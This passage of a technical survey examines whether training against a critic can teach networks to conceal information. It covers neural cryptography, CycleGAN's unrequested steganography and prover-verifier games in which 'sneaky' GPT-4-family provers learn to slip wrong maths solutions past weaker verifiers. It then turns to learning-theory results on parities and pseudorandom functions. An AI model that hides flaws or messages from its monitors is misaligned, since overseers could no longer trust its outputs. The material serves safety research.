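| 8 bits | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 16 bits | 11 | 0 | 20 | 19 |

One of the insecure 8-bit ciphers shows what went wrong with the original Eve. Write $p_i$ for the message bits, $k_i$ for the key bits, $c_i$ for the ciphertext bits and $\oplus$ for addition in which $1 \oplus 1 = 0$. Two of the outputs were

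$$c_1 = p_3 \oplus k_0, \qquad c_3 = p_1 \oplus k_0.$$

Adding $c_1$ and $c_3$ cancels the key and leaves $c_1 \oplus c_3 = p_1 \oplus p_3$, so anyone who sees the ciphertext can tell whether message bits $p_1$ and $p_3$ are equal. Leaks like this would help a codebreaker a great deal if the messages were in English, but Eve gains nothing from it because the messages are random. If Eve uses the leak and guesses 1 for both bits when they are equal, it gets both right half the time and both wrong the other half, which averages to the same score as blind guessing. No Eve, however large, could have done better on this task, so training did not push Alice and Bob to fix the leak.

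Coutinho and colleagues therefore gave Eve a different task, modelled on a standard attack in cryptography. Eve receives two messages and the ciphertext of one of them, and must identify which one Alice encrypted. The leak now helps Eve, because if bits 1 and 3 are equal in one message and different in the other, Eve can identify the right message with certainty. Eve also trained on 60 batches for every 3 that Alice and Bob received. With these changes, Alice and Bob learned the one-time pad in nearly every run.

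This is good evidence that training against a better critic can produce better concealment, even without an example of a secure cipher to copy. It is weaker evidence of how far this can go, because the experimenters built a network that could express the one-time pad directly, and an Eve with enough capacity to break the other ciphers that this network tended to learn. They note that designing such an Eve in general is a hard open problem. They also leave open whether a network could learn to encrypt a long message securely with a short key. That test would be more informative, because perfect secrecy is impossible when the message is longer than the key, so the cipher has to rely on something like a pseudorandom function.

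A later paper, *Towards Neural Network-based Communication System* by Xiong, Cai and colleagues, describes another weakness. An attacker who can run Alice on chosen messages and tamper with Alice's ciphertexts can make Bob decode something misleading. Abadi and Andersen aimed only at secrecy, so nothing in their loss trained the networks to resist tampering. The paper also criticizes the original training for maximizing Eve's error, but Abadi and Andersen had deliberately avoided that.

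In an older scheme, two networks trained on each other's outputs over a public channel until their weights matched, then used those weights as the key. Klimov, Mityagin and Shamir broke the scheme soon after it was published, in *Analysis of Neural Cryptography* (2002), and Coutinho and colleagues report that they did so in three different ways. The networks hadn't trained against an eavesdropper, so the failure is only weak evidence about what such training would have produced.

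### Image networks that hid information unasked

In the cipher experiments, the loss explicitly rewarded secrecy. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found hiding in a system whose designers had wanted something else. (Steganography is the practice of concealing a message inside something that looks ordinary.) CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs to learn from. Here one network, $F$, turned aerial photographs into street maps and another, $G$, turned maps into photographs. They trained on about 1,000 images of each kind under two demands. Discriminators pushed the outputs to look like real maps and real photographs, and a second loss,

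$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x \rVert,$$

pushed $G$ to recover the original photograph $x$ from the map that $F$ had made of it.

Those two demands conflict because many different photographs correspond to the same street map, which doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. $G$ could not reconstruct the photographs well from ordinary street maps. Yet Chu and colleagues noticed that a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared perfectly in the reconstruction, although the same area of the map looked solid grey. $F$ had written the missing detail into the map as a faint, fine-grained signal that people don't notice, and $G$ had learned to read it.

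In one test, they edited a tree into a photograph of a grass field at one spot, then at another, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, $G$ produced a photograph with both trees. The change for one tree spread far beyond the tree's location.

The signal was hidden well enough to pass the discriminator, which was trained throughout to tell generated maps from real ones, but it was otherwise fragile. A standard filter that boosts local contrast made it visible. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 nearly ruined the reconstruction, as did saving the map as an ordinary JPEG. No secret protected the signal, so anyone with a copy of $G$ could decode it. Chu and colleagues also used gradient descent to find tiny changes to arbitrary maps that made $G$ produce any photograph they chose. The changes needed became smaller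 as training went on, which they interpret as a sign that $G$ was adapting to make hiding easier. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) reports that another group later built a steganography scheme on CycleGAN's reversible translations.

CycleGAN is probably the clearest case of training discovering concealment that nobody requested. The discovery was easy because hiding a little more detail immediately reduced the loss a little, which gave gradient descent a smooth slope to follow from the start, and because a cooperating network was learning to read the signal at the same time. A policy that hides a bug from a critic usually has no network helping it in this way. Chu and colleagues suggest removing the incentive to hide information, for example by giving the map an extra channel where $F$ could store it openly.

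### Generators that fool every efficient discriminator

The discriminator in CycleGAN was one particular network. A GAN in its ideal form would solve

$$\min_G \max_f \; \Big|\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{real}}\,[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}\,[f(G(z))] \,\Big|,$$

where $z$ is the random seed that the generator $G$ turns into data and $f$ ranges over all the discriminators under consideration. It would be reassuring if a small value here meant that the generator had learned the real data. The theorem by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, rules that out if simple pseudorandom generators exist. It holds even though their generator has a fixed number of layers, however long its output, while the discriminators may be much deeper.

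Chen and colleagues also built an example generator that expands a 50-bit seed into 200 bits. Each output bit depends on only five seed bits. It is the parity of three of them, flipped if the other two are both ones. The generator is meant to imitate 200 random bits, but it can produce at most $2^{50}$ of the $2^{200}$ possible strings, so it misses almost all of them. They trained four discriminators with one to four hidden layers, each 200 units wide, and none learned to tell the generator's output from random bits. Searching all $2^{50}$ seeds, about a quadrillion, would expose the generator, so the example shows only that ordinary discriminator training fails on it.

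Chen and colleagues also show that it would be very hard to prove such a theorem without assuming that pseudorandom generators exist. Even if the discriminators had fixed depth and were only slightly larger than the data they inspect, an unconditional proof that an explicit generator fools them would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity theory.

Nobody trained the generator in either the example or the theorem. Chen and colleagues think natural GAN training is quite unlikely ever to produce one like it. They suggest that training itself may keep generators away from these solutions, and that proving this would be one way around their result. On the published evidence, the idea that training does so is still a conjecture.

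They also ask whether the difference would matter. If no efficient algorithm can tell the generated data from the real data, the generated data should work just as well in every efficient application. This seems right for pictures, but it applies poorly to the login function, where someone who knows the secret password can do what no efficient algorithm can do without it.

### Language models rewarded for convincing mistakes

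The closest experiments with language models are prover-verifier games, in which a strong model writes solutions and a weaker one judges them. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a game, run at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. The prompt tells the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky one for convincing solutions with a wrong answer. The aim was to train a helpful prover whose work is easy to check, but the sneaky prover is more relevant here because its training directly rewards hiding flaws from a critic.

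Each round starts with a new verifier, trained on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions from the provers so far. The prover then trains against this verifier, which in the main experiment had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover eventually wrote incorrect solutions that scored at least as well as the helpful prover's correct ones, but it needed more training steps each time.

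Because the two provers shared their weights, the experimenters also trained separate sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained exploitable until the fourth round of retraining. For verifiers with a hundredth, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round. But a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out badly chosen settings, but they suspect that a prover very similar to its verifier can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes. If so, using a copy of the policy as its critic could create the same problem.

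The flaws that did get through became subtler. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes and irrelevant steps, while later ones might contain a single error, such as a wrong translation of a sentence into an equation. When GPT-4 graded short portions of the solutions, the average score rose from round to round, but the worst portion still scored very low, so a larger model could still locate the flaw. Contractors working under a time limit also got worse at catching the sneaky solutions, though that result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws. This kind of concealment gets past one critic but can be caught by a better one. In other researchers' tests, some language models have got past monitors and safety screens, but those results also concern particular monitors.

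Solutions can become hard to check even when a network isn't trained against a critic. Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get correct answers, and its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve. So an obscure output isn't by itself evidence that training selected for hiding.

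### When the only reward is the verifier's score

In ordinary training, nobody tells a policy to be wrong. Kirchner and colleagues tried one variant that is closer to this, in which the prover has no assigned role and its reward is the verifier's score. They trained each prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, added its solutions to the next verifier's training data, and started again.

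The early rounds look much like the spread of flaw B in the worked example, and retraining the verifier helped here too. The number of steps before the prover's accuracy collapsed generally rose from round to round, though it sometimes fell at one verifier size. Among verifiers with up to a hundredth of the prover's compute, larger ones needed fewer rounds before the prover could train for the full 8,000 steps without collapsing. The contractors did not get clearly better or worse at judging these solutions, but that test had the same possible flaws as the other pilot.

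Two features of the experiments limit what we can conclude from them about an arms race. First, the verifier learned from problems with known answers, so any new kind of mistake it accepted could be labelled as a mistake in the next round. No one could label a flaw like the $f(\text{password}) = c$ backdoor without knowing the secret. Second, both models restarted from their original weights each round, and only the verifier's training data accumulated. A prover that kept its weights might have built on earlier tricks, but these experiments didn't test whether it would have found better ways to hide its mistakes.

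### Later prover-verifier games

The main practical problem with the original game was that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the maths problems, compared with about 80% for a prover trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) splits the prover's work between two models. The solver is trained only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check, while keeping the same answer. A sneaky translator again tries to make wrong answers convincing, and it is shown the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

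With small open models (Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators, Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier), the translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a prover trained much as in the original game. Kim and Lee note that the prover's low score could also be due to its having no chance to reason before writing the proof, so the comparison may understate the older method's accuracy. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which agrees with the 2024 result. However, Kim and Lee report only two rounds, again restarting from the original models each time, and they did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check.

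Both papers also prove that their games have the intended equilibrium when the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers then respond as well as they can. At that equilibrium, the verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover (the faithful translator in Kim and Lee's version) and rejects every incorrect solution that anyone could write. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Hammond and Adam-Day's work on neural interactive proofs (2025) also studies when the equilibria of such games correspond to valid proof systems. The 2026 paper distinguishes guarantees that limit false acceptance for every possible prover from those that limit the average error over some set of tasks. The experiments with sneaky provers measure success against the few attackers that the experimenters trained, which is weaker than either guarantee.

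The equilibrium theorems do cover every prover, but they place no limit on the verifier's computing power. Kim and Lee's proof relies on the existence of a perfect classifier of right and wrong solutions, without showing that anyone could run it. This doesn't matter for grade-school maths, since a good enough verifier could solve the problems itself. For the login function with the constant $c$, a perfect classifier would have to distinguish constants with a secret behind them from constants without one, which no efficient verifier can do.

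## Why does gradient descent fail to learn parities and cryptographic functions?

A policy that knows no cryptography could reach the backdoor $f(\text{password}) = c$ only through a series of cruder programs, each getting slightly more reward than the last. CycleGAN had such a series, because hiding slightly more detail always lowered the loss slightly. Some functions have no such series, because a nearly correct guess scores no better than a coin flip, which leaves gradient descent with no signal for how to improve. Parity is the simplest example, and the theorems about it are the main theoretical reason to doubt that gradient descent would find cryptography by itself.

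### The parity problem

Each subset $S$ of $n$ input bits defines a parity function $\chi_S(x)$, which is $-1$ if an odd number of the bits in $S$ are 1 and $+1$ otherwise. The learner is given uniformly random inputs labeled by one of these functions and has to predict the labels of new inputs. It may be designed for parities, but $S$ is secret, so the target could be any of the $2^n$ parities.

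Suppose the inputs have four bits and the secret set is {1, 3}. The input 1011 has ones in both positions, so its label is $+1$. The input 1001 has a one in position 1 but not in position 3, so its label is $-1$. Suppose the learner guesses {1, 3, 4}, which is wrong about a single bit. This guess gives the right label whenever the fourth bit is 0 and the wrong label whenever it is 1, so it is right on exactly 8 of the 16 inputs, which is no better than always answering $+1$.

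The same is true of any two different parities $S$ and $T$. When we multiply them, the bits that belong to both sets cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_x[\chi_S(x)\,\chi_T(x)] = \prod_{i \text{ in exactly one of } S,\,T} \mathbb{E}\big[(-1)^{x_i}\big] = 0,$$

because each remaining factor is $+1$ half the time and $-1$ the other half. Different parities are uncorrelated, however similar their sets.

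Ordinary tasks, by contrast, contain weak correlations that training can build on. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) gives the example of recognizing objects in photographs. The objects in a picture correlate with whether the scene is outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random starting weights probably already computes something slightly related to that pixel, which gives training a place to start. With parities, even knowing all but one of the secret bits gives no such starting point.

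### How little the gradient reveals

Let $p_w(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$, and train it with the squared loss $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[(p_w(x) - \chi_S(x))^2]$. The gradient is

$$\nabla L_S(w) = \mathbb{E}[\,p_w(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,\chi_S(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)\,].$$

The first term is the same for every target, so only the second depends on $S$. For each weight $w_j$, the second term contains the correlation between the target $\chi_S$ and the function $g_j(x) = \partial p_w(x)/\partial w_j$, which describes how a small change in $w_j$ affects the output for $x$.

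Because the parities are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1, they behave like $2^n$ perpendicular axes in the space of functions on $n$ bits. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of $g_j$ with all the parities add up to $\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]$. Adding over the weights and averaging over the possible targets gives

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_S \big\lVert \mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)] \big\rVert^2 = \frac{G^2}{2^n}, \qquad G^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla p_w(x) \rVert^2 .$$

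The variance of the gradient across the $2^n$ targets is at most $G^2/2^n$. The network's design affects this bound only through $G$, so extra depth or width won't help unless it makes $G$ exponentially large. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves the bound for the squared loss and common classification losses. The theorem covers any collection of uncorrelated targets, with the size of the collection in place of $2^n$. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) uses the same fact in a form that doesn't involve a network, which is that a fixed function with values between $-1$ and $1$ has a mean squared correlation of at most $2^{-n}$ with the parities.

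For $n = 50$, there are about $10^{15}$ possible targets, and the part of the gradient that depends on the target (the signal) has a typical size of $G/2^{25}$, or about 3 parts in 100 million of $G$. A trainer can't compute the exact average over all inputs, so it estimates the average from $N$ examples, with a sampling error of about $G/\sqrt{N}$. Reducing this error to the size of the signal takes about $2^{50}$ examples, or $10^{15}$. At a million examples per second, one step would take 36 years. Even exact averages would barely help on ordinary hardware, because the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic on numbers of size $G$ is about twice the signal.

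More steps don't help much either. The first gradient is almost the same for every target, so the weights after the first step are too. The second gradient is then taken at a point that barely depends on $S$, and the same applies to later steps. Training could still reach weights by chance where the gradient reveals $S$, but for a randomly chosen $S$ this is extremely unlikely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that one can turn this argument into a proof that gradient methods need exponentially many steps, if each gradient may contain an arbitrary error much smaller than machine precision.

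Experiments agree with the calculation above. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on random parities and found that accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the number of bits rose. At around 30 bits, where by that calculation each step needs about a billion examples, the networks did no better than guessing in a reasonable time. Abbe and Sandon drew images on a 13-by-13 grid, coloured each square black with probability 1/2, and labelled each image by whether its number of black squares was odd or even. A network with three hidden layers learned the labels of its 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The training images contained more than enough information to identify the rule, since an algebraic method described below would need fewer than 200 of them.

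A parity is much easier to learn when the secret set $S$ is small. If the learner knows that $S$ contains $k$ of the 50 bits, the number of possible targets falls from $2^{50}$ to 1,225 for $k = 2$, about 2 million for $k = 5$ and about 10 billion for $k = 10$. The number of examples needed to detect the signal also falls. This may be part of why Coutinho and colleagues' networks could learn the one-time pad, in which each ciphertext bit is the parity of only two bits.

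Abbe and Sandon generalize the calculation using cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two targets drawn at random from the same distribution. For parities of $k$ bits, it is one over the number of such parities. They prove that gradient descent with a little random noise fails whenever cross-predictability shrinks faster than one over every polynomial in $n$. For parities, this happens whenever $k$ grows with $n$, however slowly. The difficulty comes from having many possible targets that are nearly uncorrelated with one another, rather than from anything specific to parities, and good cryptographic functions share this property.

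### Learning from averages

The older explanation for the failure uses the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. In this model, the learner submits a property of labelled examples, such as "the first two bits are equal and the label is positive", along with a tolerance $\tau$. It receives a number within $\tau$ of the property's true average, but never sees the examples themselves. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman explain in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that anyone with data can answer such a query by averaging over roughly $1/\tau^2$ examples.

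Kearns wanted learning algorithms that tolerate wrong labels, and the effect of wrong labels on an average is easy to correct. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped at random, and a property that depends on the label holds for 58% of the noisy examples. If the property holds for a share $P$ of the examples with their correct labels, then $0.9P + 0.1(1-P) = 0.58$, so $P$ is 60%. Kearns proved that a correction like this converts any efficient statistical query learner into one that works with noisy labels.

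The drawback is that some easy problems become impossible. Any query $q(x,y)$ with values between $-1$ and 1 is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the label and a part $b(x)\,y$ that is proportional to it. The first part has the same average for every target, while the average of the second is the correlation between $b$ and $\chi_S$. The squares of these correlations over all $S$ add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\tau^2$ parities can have a correlation larger than $\tau$. If the answer to every query is the average of its first part, each query rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ parities.

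With 100 bits and $\tau = 0.001$, that is a million candidates out of $10^{30}$. In 1994, Avrim Blum and five co-authors proved a lower bound on the number of queries needed to learn any class containing $d$ nearly uncorrelated functions. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) states the bound as $(d\tau^2 - 1)/2$, which here is more than $6 \times 10^{23}$ queries. The survey also lists less artificial classes, including decision trees and finite automata, that contain too many parities to be learned efficiently from such queries.

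Gradient descent fits this model because each entry of the gradient is an average, over the data, of $(p_w(x) - y)\,g_j(x)$. This quantity is computed from one example at a time, so after rescaling, an approximate gradient takes one query per weight. A network with a trillion weights makes a trillion queries at each step, and it would still need about 600 billion steps to learn the 100-bit parity. This result doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption.

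### What worst-case noise leaves out

The proof relies on uninformative answers, which the model allows because an answer can have any error up to $\tau$, even one chosen to be as unhelpful as possible. Errors in real training come from rounding and from the random choice of examples, and are not chosen to be unhelpful.

A learner that gets only averages still fails when the errors are random instead of worst-case. In a variant of the model called honest statistical queries, each answer is the true average over a fresh random sample. Reyzin reports a theorem by Ke Yang that such a learner still needs on the order of $2^n$ examples in total to learn an $n$-bit parity. But a gradient computed on a small batch contains more information than one of these answers, because it has an entry for every weight, all calculated from the same few examples. Together these entries can reveal the individual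 examples. About 60 examples are enough to determine a 50-bit parity, so a learner that recovered that many could find the parity.

*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that what gradient descent can learn depends on the number of examples in each batch, $b$, and the precision of the gradient, $\rho$. If $b$ is much larger than $\log(n)/\rho^2$, gradient descent can learn nothing that a statistical query learner couldn't. If $b$ is smaller than $1/(8\rho)$, then for any efficient algorithm that learns from examples, some network simulates it when trained by gradient descent. For a precision of 0.001, the first condition requires batches of well over a million examples, while the second holds for batches of fewer than 125. With 32-bit precision, the second condition can hold for batches of up to about two million.

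Ordinary training therefore often uses small enough batches that the statistical query theorem doesn't apply. But the imitating networks are built for the purpose, with carefully chosen starting weights, so they don't show that ordinary networks learn parities. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) likewise reports that gradient descent on small batches can learn parities from a special starting point. The theorem doesn't settle whether ordinary networks can learn parities with small batches, but the experiments suggest that they still fail.

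### A single fixed parity

The theorem is also limited to targets the learner doesn't know in advance. For any one parity, some learner succeeds by always outputting that parity. Yet ordinary networks also fail on fixed parities that nobody chose at random, such as the parity of all the input bits in Abbe and Sandon's images.

Symmetry explains some of these failures. A fully connected network usually starts with independent random weights from every input, so the order of the inputs doesn't matter. If training could learn the parity of the first 25 of 50 bits, it could equally learn the parity of any other 25, and there are about $10^{14}$ ways to choose them. Learning a single fixed parity is therefore as hard as learning the whole collection. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, extend this reasoning to many kinds of symmetry. For fully connected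 networks of any depth whose random starting weights are symmetric around zero, they prove that noisy gradient descent can do noticeably better than guessing only if the target correlates noticeably with a parity of very few bits or of nearly all of them.

The parity of all the bits escapes the argument, because reordering the inputs leaves it unchanged and the collection contains only one function. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, treat this case directly. They study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

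$$N_\theta(x) = \sum_j u_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

The inputs are now $+1$ and $-1$ rather than 1 and 0. The weights start at random values from a normal distribution, and each step adds fresh noise from the same distribution. The loss is minus the average of $N_\theta(x)\,\chi_S(x)$, so a network that computes the parity exactly has a loss of $-1$ and one that has learned nothing has a loss of 0. A network with $|S| + 1$ hidden units and weights of moderate size can compute the parity exactly, so any failure is due to the training.

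Shoshani and Shamir prove that for any fixed $S$ that is large enough, the loss after $T$ steps is very likely to be within $e^{-|S|/18}$ of 0. The probability of an exception is also exponentially small in $|S|$, unless $T$ is exponentially large. The main step of the proof concerns a single hidden unit, which switches on when a weighted vote of the inputs is positive. The gradient for its weights depends on how strongly that vote correlates with the parity. When the weights are random, the mean squared correlation is below $6e^{-|S|/4}$. For 100 bits, this makes the typical correlation less than 0.00001. If all the weights were equal, the correlation could be around 0.1. The gradient would therefore help at some settings of the weights, but these are so rare that training practically never reaches them. Everywhere else, the noise overwhelms the gradient and the weights move at random.

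The theorem's constants are so large that, for the smallest network that can express the parity, trained for a million steps with noise of standard deviation 1, it applies only above roughly 2,200 bits. Real networks already struggle at 30. The theorem also assumes that noise perturbs the weights at every step by as much as their original random values. The proof depends on this noise, but the noise seems unlikely to cause the failure, because the gradients are already tiny at the random start, before any noise is added.

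Shoshani and Shamir also prove a similar result for the squared loss when the network is a single ReLU unit. They leave open the squared loss with a full hidden layer, other architectures, and ordinary gradient descent on sampled examples. They conjecture that parities are hard to learn for an extremely broad class of architectures, but acknowledge that contrived ones are exceptions.

### An easy problem for a different method

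Parities can be learned efficiently, though not by gradient descent. In the four-bit example with the secret set {1, 3}, we can write the label as 1 for odd and 0 for even. The inputs 1100 and 0110 both have label 1. Adding the two inputs bit by bit, with $1 + 1 = 0$, gives 1010, and adding their labels gives 0, which is the correct label for 1010. Each example is thus a linear equation about the secret set, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of solving simultaneous equations by adding them together, recovers the set from slightly more than $n$ examples. For 50 bits, about 60 examples and a fraction of a second are enough.

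Even a little label noise changes this. Blum and colleagues show that if each label is wrong with probability 1/4, the sum of $s$ labels is correct with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2^{-s}$. With 50 bits, working out the label of a new example by elimination means adding about 25 old labels, and the result is better than a coin flip by only about 1.5 in 100 million. Their algorithm uses many more examples to shorten the sums, but it still takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps, only slightly fewer than trying every parity. As Reyzin writes, researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm for noisy parities exists, and cryptographers have proposed encryption schemes based on variants of the problem.

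Abbe and Sandon point out that exponentially small noise in the gradients is enough to make gradient descent fail on parities, while Gaussian elimination would still work perfectly with the same amount of noise in the labels.

If learning noisy parities is hard, that also limits ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which uses real examples and no added gradient noise. Abbe and Boix-Adserà consider a function that adds up $n$ inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and returns the remainder when the sum is divided by 8. The function is fixed, public and easy to compute, and the learner sees its values with some random noise added. If the starting weights are symmetric around zero, flipping the signs of some inputs makes no difference to training. A fully connected network that could learn the function could therefore also learn it with a secret set of inputs flipped, which would be enough to solve noisy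 parity. So if noisy parity is hard, these networks cannot learn the function accurately in polynomial time, whatever their depth.

### Functions that no efficient learner can learn

Learning with rounding removes the random noise but keeps the difficulty. The secret is a vector $w$ of $n$ whole numbers between 0 and $q-1$. For an input vector $x$ of the same kind, the label is

$$f_w(x) = \frac{1}{p}\left\lfloor \frac{p}{q}\,(w \cdot x \bmod q) \right\rceil,$$

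where $p$ is smaller than $q$ and the brackets mean rounding to the nearest whole number. For example, let $q = 16$, $p = 4$, $w = (3, 7, 2)$ and $x = (5, 1, 9)$. The inner product is $15 + 7 + 18 = 40$, which leaves 8 after division by 16. A quarter of 8 is 2, so the label is 2/4. If we round halves up, remainders of 6, 7 and 9 would have given the same label. Without the rounding, every example would be an exact equation and elimination would find $w$. With it, every equation is slightly wrong, and adding equations together adds up the errors.

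Cryptographers conjecture that this problem is as hard as certain worst-case lattice problems, and several proposed quantum-resistant encryption schemes rely on its hardness. The evidence is weaker than for the related problem of learning with errors, which adds random errors instead of rounding. According to *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022), the known proofs connecting the two problems must limit how many examples the learner sees to keep $q$ reasonably small.

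Chen, Gollakota and colleagues use learning with rounding to show that even small neural networks can be infeasible to learn. The learner must approximate an unknown ReLU network with two hidden layers, given noise-free labels for inputs drawn from a normal distribution. If an efficient algorithm could learn every such network to high accuracy, then an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial time could solve learning with rounding. The result applies to all learning algorithms, not just gradient descent.

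The proof turns a hard function of whole numbers into a network that takes real numbers. In the simplest case, the hard function takes bits, and the network first converts each real number to a bit according to its sign. A ReLU network can't jump from 0 to 1, so this conversion is unreliable for numbers close to zero. The network is therefore designed to output 0 whenever one of its inputs falls in that range. Anyone with examples of the hard function can make examples for the network by using each bit as the sign of a number with a random magnitude. An algorithm that learned the network from those examples would also learn the hard function.

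They also prove, with no cryptographic assumption, that statistical query learners cannot efficiently learn these two-layer networks to high accuracy. This proof starts from parities instead of learning with rounding. They further show that even a learner that can choose its own inputs and ask for their labels cannot learn networks with a fixed number of layers if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions holds, because such networks can compute pseudorandom functions.

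Gradient descent fails on pseudorandom functions for the same reason it fails on parities. If one of the derivatives $g_j$ had a noticeable correlation with $F_k$ for a typical key $k$, an observer could estimate that correlation from examples and use it to tell $F_k$ from a truly random function. The definition of a pseudorandom function rules this out, so the part of the gradient that depends on $k$ is negligible. Unlike parities, pseudorandom functions can't be learned by any other efficient algorithm either.

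| Target | Efficient statistical query learners | All efficient learners |
|---|---|---|
| Random parity, correct labels | Fail; proved without assumptions | Succeed by Gaussian elimination |
| Random parity, noisy labels | Fail; proved without assumptions | Researchers believe they fail |
| ReLU networks with two hidden layers | Fail; proved without assumptions | Fail if learning with rounding is hard |
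| Pseudorandom functions | Fail if one-way functions exist | Fail if one-way functions exist, even when they choose the inputs |

The results in the middle column apply to one method of learning, so a different architecture, starting point or batch size might avoid them. Those in the last column are much harder to avoid, because any training run with a polynomial number of steps is an efficient algorithm. If a function is hard for every efficient learner, no choice of network or loss will let gradient descent learn it from examples, unless the starting weights already contain information about the key. But all of these theorems concern a learner that must recover a function someone else chose, and a policy that hides a flaw may be free to choose its own.

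## When can gradient descent learn such functions after all?

The theorems about what gradient descent can't learn depend on assumptions about the starting weights, the target and the information in the loss. When one of these assumptions fails, training can sometimes learn a parity or a weakened cipher. For concealment, the most important assumption is that someone else has fixed the target, because a policy can use any key to hide a flaw.

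### Networks built to imitate other learners

The most general exception needs specially chosen starting weights. With them, a network trained by stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time can imitate any polynomial-time learner, as Abbe and Sandon show in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*.

They write a program into the starting weights. Most of the network is a circuit that runs the program. Its units always operate where their response is flat, so the gradient for their weights is zero and training never alters the circuit. The rest is memory, which stores each bit as the sign of one weight. The circuit controls whether the gradient reaches that weight. The learning rate is just large enough that, after a wrong answer, one step changes an unblocked weight from $w$ to $-w$, flipping the bit. After a correct answer, the loss is zero, so no weight changes.

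The network can therefore store an example only when its answer is wrong, so the construction makes it wrong about half the time. The circuit guesses the label at random, computes what the memory should contain if the guess is right, and outputs the opposite of the guess. If the guess is right, the output is wrong and the update writes the example into memory; otherwise the output is correct and nothing changes. For a 50-bit parity, the network needs about 100 examples to fill its memory, after which the circuit computes every answer by Gaussian elimination.

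Nobody expects this from an ordinary network. Random starting weights contain no elimination routine and no memory that a circuit can write to, and the loss doesn't fall when a network learns only half of an elimination routine. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to train the kind of network their theorem describes. The theorem matters because any proof that gradient descent fails to learn these functions must now assume something more, such as ordinary starting weights or large batches. The network also can't learn more than the algorithm it imitates can, so it still can't learn pseudorandom functions.

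Even averaging over all the data doesn't always prevent this kind of imitation. In *Is ML-Based Cryptanalysis Inherently Limited?*, Shafran, Malach and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who can only request gradients averaged over the whole data set, but can choose a new model and loss for each request. With one request, the attacker can tell whether none, one or several of the examples begin with a given string of bits. The attacker starts with short strings, extends the ones that occur and eventually recovers every example. For 1,000 examples of 64 bits each, this takes on the order of 64,000 requests. The attacker can then run any conventional attack on the recovered data. A second construction achieves the same with plain gradient descent, where the attacker makes all the choices before training starts.

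This doesn't contradict the statistical query bounds, because the averages here are exact and cover a finite set of examples. Shafran and colleagues leave noisy gradients as an open problem and acknowledge that their carefully crafted models and losses may not reflect common practice.

### Parities of a few bits

Gradient descent can learn sparse parities, in which only $k$ of the $n$ bits matter, without any special construction. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network from random starting weights on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. For every combination of network and parity, there was a learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as $n^{O(k)}$, a power of $n$ whose exponent is at most proportional to $k$.

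In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then jumped. If training were finding the answer by lucky guessing, some runs would succeed almost immediately, but none did in a million repetitions. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on the examples drawn.

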